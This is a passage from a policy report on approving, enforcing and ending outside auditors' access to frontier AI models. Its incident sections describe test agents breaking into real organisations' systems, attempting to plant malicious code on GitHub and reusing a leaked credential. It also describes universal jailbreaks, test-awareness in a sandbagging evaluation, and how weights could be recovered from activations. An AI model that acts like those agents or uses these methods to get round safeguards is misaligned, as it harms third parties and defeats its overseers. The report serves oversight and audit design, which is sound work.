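Anthropic has also tried a form of shared approval with a government body. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial with what is now the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them.

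OpenMined put the model weights and the institute's questions in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that can prove which code it ran. The institute couldn't see the weights, and Anthropic couldn't see the questions, although it could read the code. The enclave's certificates showed that it had run only code that both sides had approved. This was in effect a 2-of-2 approval rule that neither side could break without the other being able to tell.

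Once the model and questions were in the enclave, the test took under two hours, not counting the time needed to agree on the code and set everything up. This method suits a fixed set of questions. The hypothetical team looking for a hidden objective would keep changing its tests based on what it found, and each change could need two new approvals. The team and the developer could avoid many of these approvals by approving a set of tools in advance and letting the team choose how to use them.

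### The internet's root key

The internet's domain name system turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone is at the top of this system. A cryptographic key signs the keys that protect the root zone, so that computers can detect forged records. Anyone who misused this key could undermine trust in the whole system.

The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, which coordinates the internet's names and numbers, sets out who can use the root key. The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices inside secure facilities, and activating a device takes three of seven "crypto officers". The officers come from separate organisations and can't be affiliated with the key's operator, ICANN (the nonprofit that contracts with the operator) or Verisign (a company that helps run the root zone). At least three officers have to stay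 for as long as the device is active.

Each officer brings a key that opens a safe deposit box holding the credentials for activating the device, according to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. The officers also watch the ceremony and report publicly on whether it went properly. Every smartcard has the PIN 11223344, which IANA publishes in the policy. The security comes from the locked boxes and the people in the room, so a secret PIN would add little protection and could be forgotten.

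Restoring the backup can require a higher threshold. IANA splits the key that protects the backups into seven shares, five of which are needed to rebuild it. No person or organisation may ever hold the complete key. Losing three shares would make the key impossible to rebuild, so IANA requires every holder to prove once a year that they still have theirs.

The higher threshold is more secure but harder to meet. If each of the seven people had a 70% chance of being available on a given day, at least three would be available 97% of the time, but at least five only 65% of the time. The lower threshold makes sense for a routine ceremony that has to happen, and the higher one for a rare recovery that would give someone much more power.

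The schedule also leaves room for delays. The operator must be able to hold a ceremony with 30 days' notice. *DNSSEC Information* listed the 62nd ceremony for August 12, 2026, to sign keys for the last quarter of the year, leaving about seven weeks to fix any problem before the quarter began. Signatures normally can't expire more than 180 days in the future, which limits how long one ceremony's approval lasts.

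An earlier US government proposal, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have split the root key among several organisations. In the current system, the operator keeps the complete key in its devices, but outsiders control whether the operator can use those devices. The current system is a better model for AI audits because the weights could stay on the developer's servers while outside approvers unlocked the auditor's session.

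Crypto officers check that a known procedure is followed, and don't have to decide whether signing the keys is a good idea. The key-signing ceremonies are good evidence that separate organisations can share control of a valuable asset for years, but much weaker evidence of how such organisations would judge a disputed request for training data.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses an objection rule for requests that are almost certain to be disputed. Under its Article IX, any member state can request an inspection of any site in another member state to resolve a question about compliance. The director-general of the organisation that enforces the treaty checks that the request is complete. The accused state must get at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border.

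The organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the state that made the request nor the accused state can take part in the decision. Members who abstain or miss the meeting effectively help the inspection go ahead, because the threshold is based on all members and not just those who vote. The council can keep discussing the case afterwards, but this can't delay the inspectors.

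Inspections can last up to 84 hours. The accused state must provide access to establish the relevant facts, but it can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. If it offers less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to agree on another way to show that it has complied. The inspectors' report must assess how well the state cooperated. The council then considers whether the request was an abuse and whether the requesting state should pay some of the costs.

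No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, although the right to request one is, as written, one of the strongest access rights in any treaty. The organisation that implements the convention carried out more than 5,000 other inspections in its first 17 years.

States have had occasions to use the power. In April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, partly because one of the targets was a questionable choice.

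The risks to the applicant are a more likely obstacle than the voting rule, under which a request goes ahead unless 31 governments agree within hours to stop it. Requesting an inspection amounts to a public accusation, and the accused state may retaliate with a request of its own. The applicant also has to explain the basis for its suspicion, which could expose its spies or surveillance methods. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because someone moved the evidence, the accused state can claim to have been cleared.

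States also have less confrontational options. A state can ask another for an explanation, which is due within 10 days, or take the matter to the council. These options resolve some doubts with little effort, but they also make it easier to keep putting off a challenge. An unused power may still deter cheating, though probably less each time a suspected violation passes without a challenge.

AI auditors could be just as reluctant. METR and Redwood already worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. If an auditor could demand access only by accusing a company of wrongdoing, it might never do so, even under a very favourable voting rule. Most access should therefore come from regularly scheduled audits, supplemented by special requests. A regulator could make these requests on an auditor's behalf, giving the company less reason to punish the auditor.

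### Diffuse blame

When several parties share a decision, each may assume that another has checked the difficult part, and if the weights then leak, each can point out that the others also approved. For example, the regulator may trust the security reviewer to have read the network plans, while the reviewer assumes that the developer wouldn't have agreed to anything dangerous.

Routine makes this worse. In the same February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that employees' reviews of its coding agent's commands seemed weak against even simple attempts to disguise harmful ones. It thought employees had probably become less careful because their reviews almost never found anything malicious. An approver who has seen 200 honest audit requests may likewise read the next one less carefully.

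Even a moderate loss of care by approvers could cancel the benefit of voting. If each of three approvers wrongly approved 15% of bad requests instead of 5%, a 2-of-3 vote would wrongly approve about 6.1%, compared with 5% for a single approver who remained careful.

To prevent this, each approver should write down what they checked and why they voted as they did before seeing the other votes. A named person should sign for each organisation. A later review should judge each vote separately, so that approvers who voted no aren't blamed for the leak and those who voted yes can't excuse themselves by saying that two others agreed. Occasional test requests with planted flaws would show who was still reading carefully. The person running the tests would have to stop any that were approved before access opened.

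### Deadlock

A 2-of-3 vote can't end in a tie if everyone votes yes or no, but it can still stall if approvers don't answer or if they agree to different versions of the request. For example, the developer might approve only queries, the security reviewer might approve queries and data search, and the regulator might approve queries, data search and activations, so that no version has two approvals.

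The approvers can solve this by voting on each item separately. In this example, queries would get three votes, data search two and activations one, so the audit could begin with queries and data search. The auditor should first say which items depend on each other, because partial access is no use if the missing item is essential to the question.

Each request needs a deadline and a default outcome if an approver doesn't answer in time. The default has to match the risk, so silence could count as consent for queries and as refusal for copies of the weights. If silence always meant refusal, an approver could block every audit by ignoring its email, and if it always meant consent, an overworked approver could let a dangerous request through. Each organisation should also name a substitute for its approver. The root-zone system has seven officers when only three are needed, as well as emergency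 procedures in case too few can attend.

IANA found another remedy in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. If the operator has good reason to think it may be unable to hold future ceremonies, it can now sign further ahead and hold the extra signatures back until they are due. Both the operator and the company that uses the signatures must agree, with their executives' approval. AI approvers could similarly agree in advance on basic access to incident records that any one of them could grant in an emergency.

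Vetoes need stricter limits. A party that uses its veto should have to give reasons within a few days and propose a safer alternative, and the auditor should be able to ask a judge to overrule the veto. Without these limits, a developer with a veto would have nearly as much power as one that approves access alone.

### Accountability, speed and misuse with shared votes

Shared approval can make decisions more accountable because outsiders can compare each party's reasons. If the regulator and security reviewer approve a request and the developer calls it too dangerous, outsiders can ask the developer what the others missed. But this depends on the approvers publishing their votes and reasons, with secrets removed. If they announced only the result, it would be harder to hold anyone responsible than if one body had decided. Voting also doesn't give the auditor a right of appeal, so the law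 would have to provide one separately.

A majority vote could be quick enough for most audits if the approvers reviewed the request at the same time and had a deadline, but requiring unanimity would often be too slow. The arithmetic excludes setup time, and the root-zone and enclave examples both relied on detailed procedures or code agreed beforehand. Three organisations that first met on the day of an incident would probably need the first week to negotiate the rules.

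Joint approval mainly protects against misuse. A corrupt auditor would have to deceive or bribe at least two approvers, and a developer couldn't keep out a critical auditor on its own. A regulator couldn't use an audit for political purposes unless another approver cooperated. However, every approver needs to read documents about the developer's security and the auditor's suspicions. If each of three organisations had an independent 1% chance of leaking those documents, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3%. The approvers should therefore see a description of the sensitive assets, not the assets themselves, unless they have to inspect the system to check that the description is true.

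## Enforcing, recording and ending access

Once the approvers agree, someone at the developer has to set up the accounts, permissions and physical security that their written decision requires. For the hypothetical team looking for a hidden objective, this means giving four people different rights to two checkpoints and a search tool. Software can enforce some terms of the approval, such as the end date, but others, such as a promise not to work for a rival, depend on people keeping their word.

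### Turning the approval into technical rules

Each person needs a named account, because the log of a shared account wouldn't show whether Lindqvist or Walsh opened a file. They sign in with a password and a hardware key, a small device they plug in or tap, so someone who steals only the password can't get in. Under the principle of least privilege, each account opens only what that person's work requires. Walsh can search the training data but can't read activations, and Lindqvist and Adeyemi can read activations but can't search the data.

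| Term of the approval | Technical rule | What the rule can't ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Four named people | Personal accounts, each tied to a hardware key | That nobody else is looking at the screen |
| Activations from up to four layers | The interface rejects requests for other layers | That the numbers come from the right model |
| Activations only to test a suspected objective | The interface stays locked until the team files a written description | That later requests really test that objective |
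| 30 business days | Accounts expire automatically | That the team forgets what it learned |
| Exports of up to 100 megabytes | Every file leaves through one gateway that counts the data | That nobody photographs a document |
| No sharing of the team's prompts with staff who train the model | Those staff have no permission to open the prompts | That a colleague with permission doesn't pass them on |
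| No work for another AI developer during the audit | None | That the auditor keeps the promise |

Programs often sign in with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the string can use it without a physical device. METR (2026) described how it responded when someone stole one of its keys. It alerted the AI company concerned, and METR's security consultant, Calif, separately checked for other break-ins. METR concluded that the thief had compromised only that key. It then tightened its rules on putting credentials on devices and systems it doesn't control, and added spending alerts to its keys where possible.

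A spending alert can reveal a stolen key only after the thief has run up a large bill. A developer can reduce the risk beforehand by issuing keys that work only from the auditor's network and expire after a day.

### RUSI's division of duties

Hurel and colleagues list controls for seven kinds of risk and assign each group of controls either to the developer or to the developer and evaluator jointly. The table gives the main controls.

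| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures and contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves, no-export environments, watermarked outputs | Session logs, staff screening, destruction of data |
| Rebuilding a model's capabilities | Separate compartments, access limited to the task | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns, a ban on collecting data for distillation |
| Jailbreaks | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment | Time limits, agreed ways to disclose weaknesses |
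| Weaponisation | Tiers of access based on clearance or scope | Vetting, a deadline in hours for reporting dangerous capabilities, legal protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving, secure handling environments | Training, rules for unexpected discoveries, a duty to report incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Hardware keys, multifactor authentication, least privilege | Monitoring for unusual activity, a security assessment before access |
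| Access that outlasts the audit | Automatic expiry | Regular account checks, termination checklists |

The developer is responsible for every technical control. In the last column, the developer alone handles need-to-know approval and the review of query patterns, and the two sides share everything else.

This makes sense, since the developer runs the servers, but it also gives the developer a second chance to refuse access. A judge could approve access to four layers, and an engineer could then decide that the auditor needs to know about only two. To prevent this, the approval should require the developer to report any extra restriction to the approver. The auditor could also test every approved function before the 30 days start, so that a missing permission doesn't use up audit time.

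Shared duties need to be split into separate tasks for each side, or each may leave them to the other. For example, if a member of the audit team resigns, the auditor's employer could be required to tell the developer the same day, and the developer could be required to close that person's account within an hour of being told.

The list has no separate entry for tampering with a model, even though Hurel and colleagues gave write access the worst ratings in their risk matrix. Allowing fine-tuning only on a separate copy would address most of that gap. Their paper also focuses on harm that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and largely sets aside the risk of models misbehaving on their own. Evaluators' controls failed to contain that risk two months after the paper came out.

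### Four ways to study a model without taking the weights

**An activation interface** lets the auditor send a prompt and get back the numbers from the approved layers. If it also accepts changes, the auditor can use a "steering vector", a set of numbers that pushes the activations in a chosen direction, such as towards caution, to see how the model's behaviour changes. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists this among the techniques available to an evaluator who sees only individual layers. The auditor can't use methods that the interface doesn't support, and has to trust that the developer is returning activations from the right model and prompt. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with swapped answers showed how hard that can be to check.

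The developer has to trust the auditor not to work out the weights from the activations. Many steps inside a model just multiply each input by a weight and add the results. Suppose a step has two inputs and two secret weights, a and b. The interface shows that inputs of 1 and 2 produce 8, and that inputs of 3 and 1 produce 9:

> a + 2b = 8
>
> 3a + b = 9

The only solution is a = 2 and b = 3, so two observations determine both weights. A step with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights, but each token supplies one equation for every output. About nine prompts of 1,000 tokens could therefore be enough to recover them all, if the equations are independent and the numbers are precise.

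This attack needs the values immediately before and after the same step. A developer can block it by returning activations only from points further apart, with more complicated operations in between. The team's export limit would also help, because the recovered weights would take about 134 megabytes at two bytes each.

There is little evidence of how well such interfaces work on frontier models, given the lack of white-box pilots that Charnock and colleagues noted.

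**A supervised room** at the developer suits code, documents and training data. The auditor can follow a clue from one record to the next and ask staff questions, but can't take files away or use tools that the developer hasn't installed. The auditor has to trust that the machine holds everything relevant and that nobody is reading the notes. The developer relies on screening and supervision. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use document rooms and escorts, but warn that these safeguards take up the time of staff who may have no experience running them.

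In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". A year later, OpenAI hosted METR and Redwood for both the Hugging Face investigation and its summer pilot, which used escorts and company devices. These engagements are good evidence that two or three people can examine records on site, but neither tested whether outsiders can run large experiments on a model's internals on site.

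Anthropic, OpenMined and the UK AI Security Institute used a **trusted execution environment**, or secure enclave, in their trial. The hardware isolates a computation even from the machine's owner. The auditor and developer first agree on the code. When the machine loads it, the chip computes a hash, a short value that would change if anyone altered the code, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Each side checks the signature and the hash. The developer then releases the key to its encrypted weights, and the auditor releases the key to the encrypted test questions. The enclave outputs only what the agreed code allows.

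The auditor can test the real weights while keeping the questions secret, but can't improvise. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The auditor also needs evidence that the developer loaded the right model, since a certificate for the code doesn't establish which weights were loaded. The developer could publish a fingerprint of the weights it gives customers, but someone would still have to check that the customers' servers use them.

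Enclaves can leak through side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Hurel and colleagues list these attacks as a way to steal a model from the servers that run it. Someone with physical access to the machine, usually the developer or its cloud provider, may be able to attack the hardware directly. A mistake in the agreed code could also make it output more than either side intended.

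Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time.

**Auditor code run by the developer** needs no special hardware. The auditor writes an analysis, the developer's engineers read and run it, and the auditor gets the results. The code can use gradients, activations or training data that the auditor never sees. The auditor has to trust the developer to run the code unchanged, on the right model and the complete data. The developer has to check that a program supposed to return averages doesn't hide pieces of the weights in its output.

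Each round also takes time. If the developer needed two business days to review and run a program, the team could do only 15 rounds in its 30 days, including any that failed because of a typo. The team could test its code on an open model first to catch simple mistakes. A developer's search can also miss records, as OpenAI's first search for the Hugging Face investigators did.

The hypothetical team would probably do best with an interface for activations and a supervised room for the training data, because its questions will change as it learns more. An enclave is better for a fixed test that the developer shouldn't see in advance. Developer-run code suits an occasional calculation on data too sensitive to show anyone.

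### Approved tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, discovered that AI agents in their tests had acted against real targets. Both had been running exercises in which agents try to break into simulated networks.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

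Irregular's tests were supposed to be offline, and the models were told they were, but a configuration error had left the machines connected to the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later counted a fourth incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models also broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

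| Stage | AISI | Anthropic's models at Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 25 | Earliest incident in April |
| Detection | July 28, by security monitoring | July 23 to 24, in a review of old transcripts |
| Containment | Within about an hour of the alert | Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23 |
| Start to detection | Three days | About three months |
| Notice to others | AISI told OpenAI on August 3 | Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations on July 27 |

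Both responses were quick once someone noticed the problem. AISI noticed sooner because its security team spotted data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. But this general monitoring raised the alarm only after the fact, and AISI wasn't monitoring the test itself as it ran. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusions.

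Logs from a hacking test are hard to monitor because hacking is expected in them and doesn't by itself indicate a problem. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found six bad runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary runs would have raised about 1,410 false alarms. A network alarm would have been much simpler, because in a test meant to be offline, any outside connection is a fault, whatever the agent is trying to do.

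### Approving the test conditions

The danger in these incidents came from the combination of a capable agent, missing safeguards and a route to the internet. Vetting the people and assets more carefully wouldn't have prevented them, since AISI is an expert government body, Irregular is an established partner of the leading labs, and both had permission to use the models. Approval gates therefore have to cover the test conditions as well.

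The hypothetical team asks the developer to switch off output filters and doesn't mention the internet in its request. The omission is acceptable while the model only returns text. If the team wanted to let the model run programs, it would need to list the tools, the addresses those tools could reach, what the model would be told about its limits, who would watch the test live and what would make them stop it.

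Someone also has to check that a test's actual conditions match the approved ones. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary, observes that a test can have the right scope but the wrong environment. Anthropic and Irregular had a misunderstanding about internet access and still give different accounts of it. Anthropic describes three fictional scenarios, while Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single one. Before the first run, a person who didn't build the environment should try to reach an outside address from inside it. They should repeat this after every change and save the configuration with the approval.

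Time pressure makes such checks easier to skip. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations involving thousands of simulations. It normally checks that its fictional company names don't belong to anyone, but it missed the real domain in this case. People register new domains constantly, so a name that was unused last month may now be taken.

On October 16, three US agencies published voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents of this kind. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they recommend limiting agents to a strict list of permitted addresses, reached through a monitored gateway, and starting or resuming tests only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Those leaders belong to the organisation running the test, which usually wants it to go ahead, so an outside approver would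 still be useful. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), operators should also expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently.

A list of permitted addresses may not be enough, because an agent could misuse a permitted site. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and GitHub would be an obvious site to permit because it hosts so much software. But the most serious incident was an attempt to insert malicious code into a GitHub project. The gateway would have to allow downloads from GitHub while blocking new accounts, messages and code submissions. Copying the necessary tools into the test environment beforehand would be even safer.

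Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. This is a fair objection to a complete ban, since a test that is too artificial could make a dangerous model look harmless, but it doesn't justify open access by default. AISI now requires a specific reason for each grant of internet access, and OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

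Weak controls also delay audits. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. About two months later, on October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations.

### Who keeps the logs

An access log records who connected and when, which files they opened, and what they did. Developers normally keep these logs, so a developer under audit would control evidence about its own conduct.

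Someone reading the log could work out the team's methods without opening the team's notes. If Walsh searches the training data for flattery and Adeyemi requests activations the next day for 300 prompts that ask for praise, a reader could guess which objective they suspect. A dishonest developer could then delete documents or train the model to pass on those prompts. Even an honest developer could spoil the test by accident if the prompts ended up in its training data, because later models might then pass without being any safer.

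Splitting the records would be safer than switching off logging, which the European Commission can require. The developer's security team would see live logs of account names, times, locations and the amount of data, which is enough to notice Lindqvist's account signing in from two countries at once. An independent custodian would receive the prompts and search terms in encrypted form and open them if there were an alarm. The custodian could be the security reviewer from the 2-of-3 vote, with the decryption key split among the three approvers.

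Under this arrangement, the security team can't read the prompts, so it could miss an auditor who extracts secrets a few ordinary-looking queries at a time. The custodian could check a random sample of prompts for this and tell the developer only about violations.

Hashes can make it hard to rewrite a log unnoticed. The software gives each entry a fingerprint calculated from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

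> fingerprint of entry n = hash(fingerprint of entry n − 1, entry n)

Changing Monday's entry would change every fingerprint after it. If the auditor writes down the last fingerprint each evening, the developer can't alter that day's log later without creating a mismatch. The method doesn't detect actions that the developer's software never recorded, so the auditor should also compare the log with a separate source, such as network records.

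Evaluators' own logs are also evidence, so deleting them promptly can be a mistake. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI searched about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic could find incidents from April only because it still had the records. It has since agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look for problems that Anthropic's own review missed. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance how the parties will share transcripts, which avoids negotiating during an emergency.

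### Revocation, deletion and memory

Closing the team's four accounts might not end its access. An API key might still work, a program might still be running, or a session opened before the deadline might continue after it. Hurel and colleagues rate access to the computing infrastructure as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. On the final day, someone other than the person who closed the accounts should try every old password and key and record whether each one fails.

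Models can also leave access behind. During AISI's tests, an OpenAI model found and reused a GitHub credential that another company's agent had left publicly visible. Whoever ends a test has to look for accounts and credentials the agents created, because these won't be on any list of approved users.

The developer must be able to cut off access immediately if it suspects a break-in, but it could also abuse that power when the auditors are close to finding something embarrassing. A reasonable rule would let the developer suspend an account at once but require it to give the approver its reasons within one business day. If the approver rejected them, the developer would have to restore the account and add the lost time to the audit.

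Nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file, though a signed certificate of destruction makes a lie easier to punish. Encrypting every copy with the same key gives stronger assurance, because destroying the key makes all of them unreadable, including forgotten backups. This fails if someone kept a copy of the key or saved a decrypted version of the file, so it works best when the key has never left an enclave or similar hardware.

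It is safer not to make copies in the first place, so the hypothetical team leaves the most sensitive material on the developer's servers.

The developer can't revoke what the auditors remember. If Walsh learns how the company filters its training data, she will still know it after her account closes. Exclusivity rules can only delay her from taking that knowledge to a rival, and under a non-disclosure agreement she can be punished for disclosing it deliberately if someone can prove she did. The only technical control over what she remembers comes before the audit begins, when the approver decides which documents she can open.

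## The designs compared on three audits

Auditors usually have little time before a model's release, and approving an audit and setting up its controls use some of that time. A routine pre-release test therefore mainly shows how fast each approval design is. An investigation after an incident shows who controls the audit's scope, and a refused request shows whether anyone can overrule the developer.

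### How long testers get before a release

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that companies and evaluators have published. An AI model did most of the research and a person checked parts of it, so small errors are possible. The table shows a selection and adds GPT-5.6, using dates from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

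| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
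| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private security-testing firms | More than a month |

Companies don't publish testing times for many models, so these times may not be typical. Only the firms that tested GPT-5.6 clearly had more than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Anthropic approved Apollo's access to Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo received a first checkpoint twelve days before the model's release and a second two days later. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

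Longer tests have a drawback too. The developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days, so the evaluators' results may not apply to the version customers get.

### GPT-5.5's unverified safeguards

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI tried to get around the safeguards that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI reported that AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on many requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, and AISI's experts developed it in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final configuration before the release because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

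OpenAI also had evidence from outside testers who had run their own attacks. The final configuration blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they found that OpenAI had verified. But blocking known attacks is weaker evidence than withstanding a new attempt by the people who broke the previous version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though it doesn't claim that the model was dangerous.

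A different approver wouldn't have prevented this problem, because OpenAI had already approved the test and the fault was in the version it delivered. The approval could have helped if it had specified the final configuration, required OpenAI to check that AISI had received it, and reserved time for a second attempt. The first attack took six hours, so a retest would probably have taken days rather than weeks.

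AISI had much better access to GPT-5.6 and could read the chain of thought of the AI monitor that checks the model's answers, as well as the exact wording of the rules the monitor applies. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported and released the model on July 9, although AISI expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

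### A routine test with ten days to go

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and shared preliminary findings on November 14. Suppose another auditor also has ten days before a release and needs at least five of them for testing.

- **Developer alone:** The developer approves the request on the first day and opens the accounts on the second. The auditor has about nine days.
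- **Government alone:** The European Commission may have no power over an unreleased model, and a regulator following the EU's platform-data rules could take 80 working days. The auditor probably has no time left.
- **Judge:** If the judge requires seven days' notice, as the US surveillance court normally does, the auditor has three days at most. Urgent approval would leave about nine, but the access could end after three working days if the judge doesn't confirm it.
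- **Two of three approvers:** If replies take ten days on average and follow the same pattern as in the earlier calculation, the chance of getting two within five days is only 34%. If they take two days on average, it rises to 98%.

Government approval fails first, because even an official who wanted the test might lack the power to order it in time. AISI's pre-release tests don't count as government approval, because the developer invites AISI to run them.

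The developer is the fastest approver, but it also sets the release date. It can approve a test within an hour and still leave AISI only three working days for testing before release. A law could forbid release until the auditor has had ten days of working access. Each day the developer spent fixing the auditor's accounts would then delay its own launch.

Even ten full days may not be enough to establish whether a model behaves well when nobody is testing it. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score would count against it. The model scored 99.6%, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that this might be an alignment test. Investigating whether that awareness changed the model's behaviour would take longer and might require access to its internals.

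### An investigation after an incident

The Hugging Face break-in provides real dates for two of the designs. METR and Redwood had OpenAI's approval and started work 16 days after the attack ended. The European Commission had OpenAI's written answers after 19 weeks.

A judge could order the developer to preserve its records the same day someone applied. Under an urgent procedure like Britain's, investigators could also start reading them that day. Three approvers could act as fast only if they had already agreed on an emergency rule.

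Approval by the developer alone is fast, but it is the first design to fail in this case. The agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An investigator may learn more by starting a week later with permission to ask those questions than by starting on the first day without it.

The order to preserve evidence has to cover encryption keys as well as files. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and has tightened access to them. This helps protect the weights from thieves, but anyone who destroyed the only key to a checkpoint would make the evidence in it unreadable. The judge should require the developer to keep the keys and to have someone outside the company hold a share or a sealed copy of each one.

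A government approver has a similar conflict of interest when a public body is involved in the incident. For example, AISI investigated the July incident in its own tests. If an outside auditor had requested AISI's logs under a government gate, another part of the same government would have decided whether to release them. A judge would be a more credible approver for that request.

A judge can still preserve only the records that someone knows to request, and investigators may not notice what is missing until they have read the first ones. The order should therefore let them request related records without a new hearing each time.

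### A refused request for internals and training data

Suppose the hypothetical team looking for a hidden objective asks for activations and a search of the post-training data, and the developer refuses both. The table shows what could happen next.

| Design | Next step | Time from refusal to access |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The team can publicise the refusal, if its contract allows | None unless the developer changes its mind |
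| Government alone | The team asks the authority to open its own evaluation | Unknown, because the Commission hadn't yet used its power by early December 2026 |
| Judge | The team applies, and the judge hears both sides | About four weeks with a specialised panel |
| Two of three approvers | The regulator and the security reviewer must both vote yes | 15 days on average, if each takes ten on average and the developer then complies |

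The estimate of four weeks before a judge includes one week each for the developer's reply, a technical adviser's study of the request, the hearing and decision, and a pause for an appeal. The developer could set up the accounts during the pause and keep them locked until it ended. Without a specialised panel, the process could take over a year, as it did in The New York Times' lawsuit.

Developer approval again fails first, because the developer's refusal is final. The 2-of-3 vote is in theory quicker than a judge, but it fails next if the approvers have no legal power to make the developer open the accounts. The regulator might have that power, but the audit team can't make the regulator act.

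A refusal can also be correct. The developer could reasonably cite the AuditBench results as an argument against sharing activations, and its training data may contain personal information that it can't mask reliably. A good approver would consider the two items separately and ask what the developer has given other auditors. If OpenAI refused this team the kind of training data that, according to ITPro, it gives its own assessors, it would have to explain what made this request different. The team's weaker security might justify the refusal, but its reputation for harsh reports wouldn't.

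### How the designs compare

In this table, "data" means events involving AI companies and their auditors or regulators. "Analogy" means the record of a different kind of approval or order, such as a surveillance warrant. "Reasoning" means an argument or calculation based on neither.

| Design | Accountability | Speed | Misuse by auditors | Misuse by approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Weak: it can refuse without giving reasons (data) | Same-day start if it is willing, no limit on delay if it isn't (data) | Low risk: it can require escorts and company devices, and close accounts at once (reasoning) | High risk: OpenAI limited the scope of an investigation into its own incident (data) |
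| Government alone | Good when it orders access, poor when it does nothing (reasoning) | Slow: written answers came 19 weeks after the attack (data) | Medium risk: the usual controls apply, but the agency attracts spies (reasoning) | Medium risk: officials may act for political reasons (analogy) |
| Judge | Strong: the judge gives reasons and both sides can appeal (analogy) | Days with a standing court, over a year in a lawsuit (analogy) | Medium risk: a false application can succeed (analogy) | Low risk: the judge has no stake in the model (reasoning) |
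| Two of three approvers | Medium: good if they publish their votes, poor if blame spreads (reasoning) | Days with agreed deadlines, weeks without (reasoning) | Low risk: a dishonest auditor must get past two organisations (analogy) | Low risk, unless one approver controls another (reasoning) |

Only four of the 16 entries rest on data, and three of those are about the developer. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to developers, because their failures are on record while most of the failures of the alternatives are still hypothetical. A real AI panel might be slow, timid or easy for companies to influence.

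### A tiered gate

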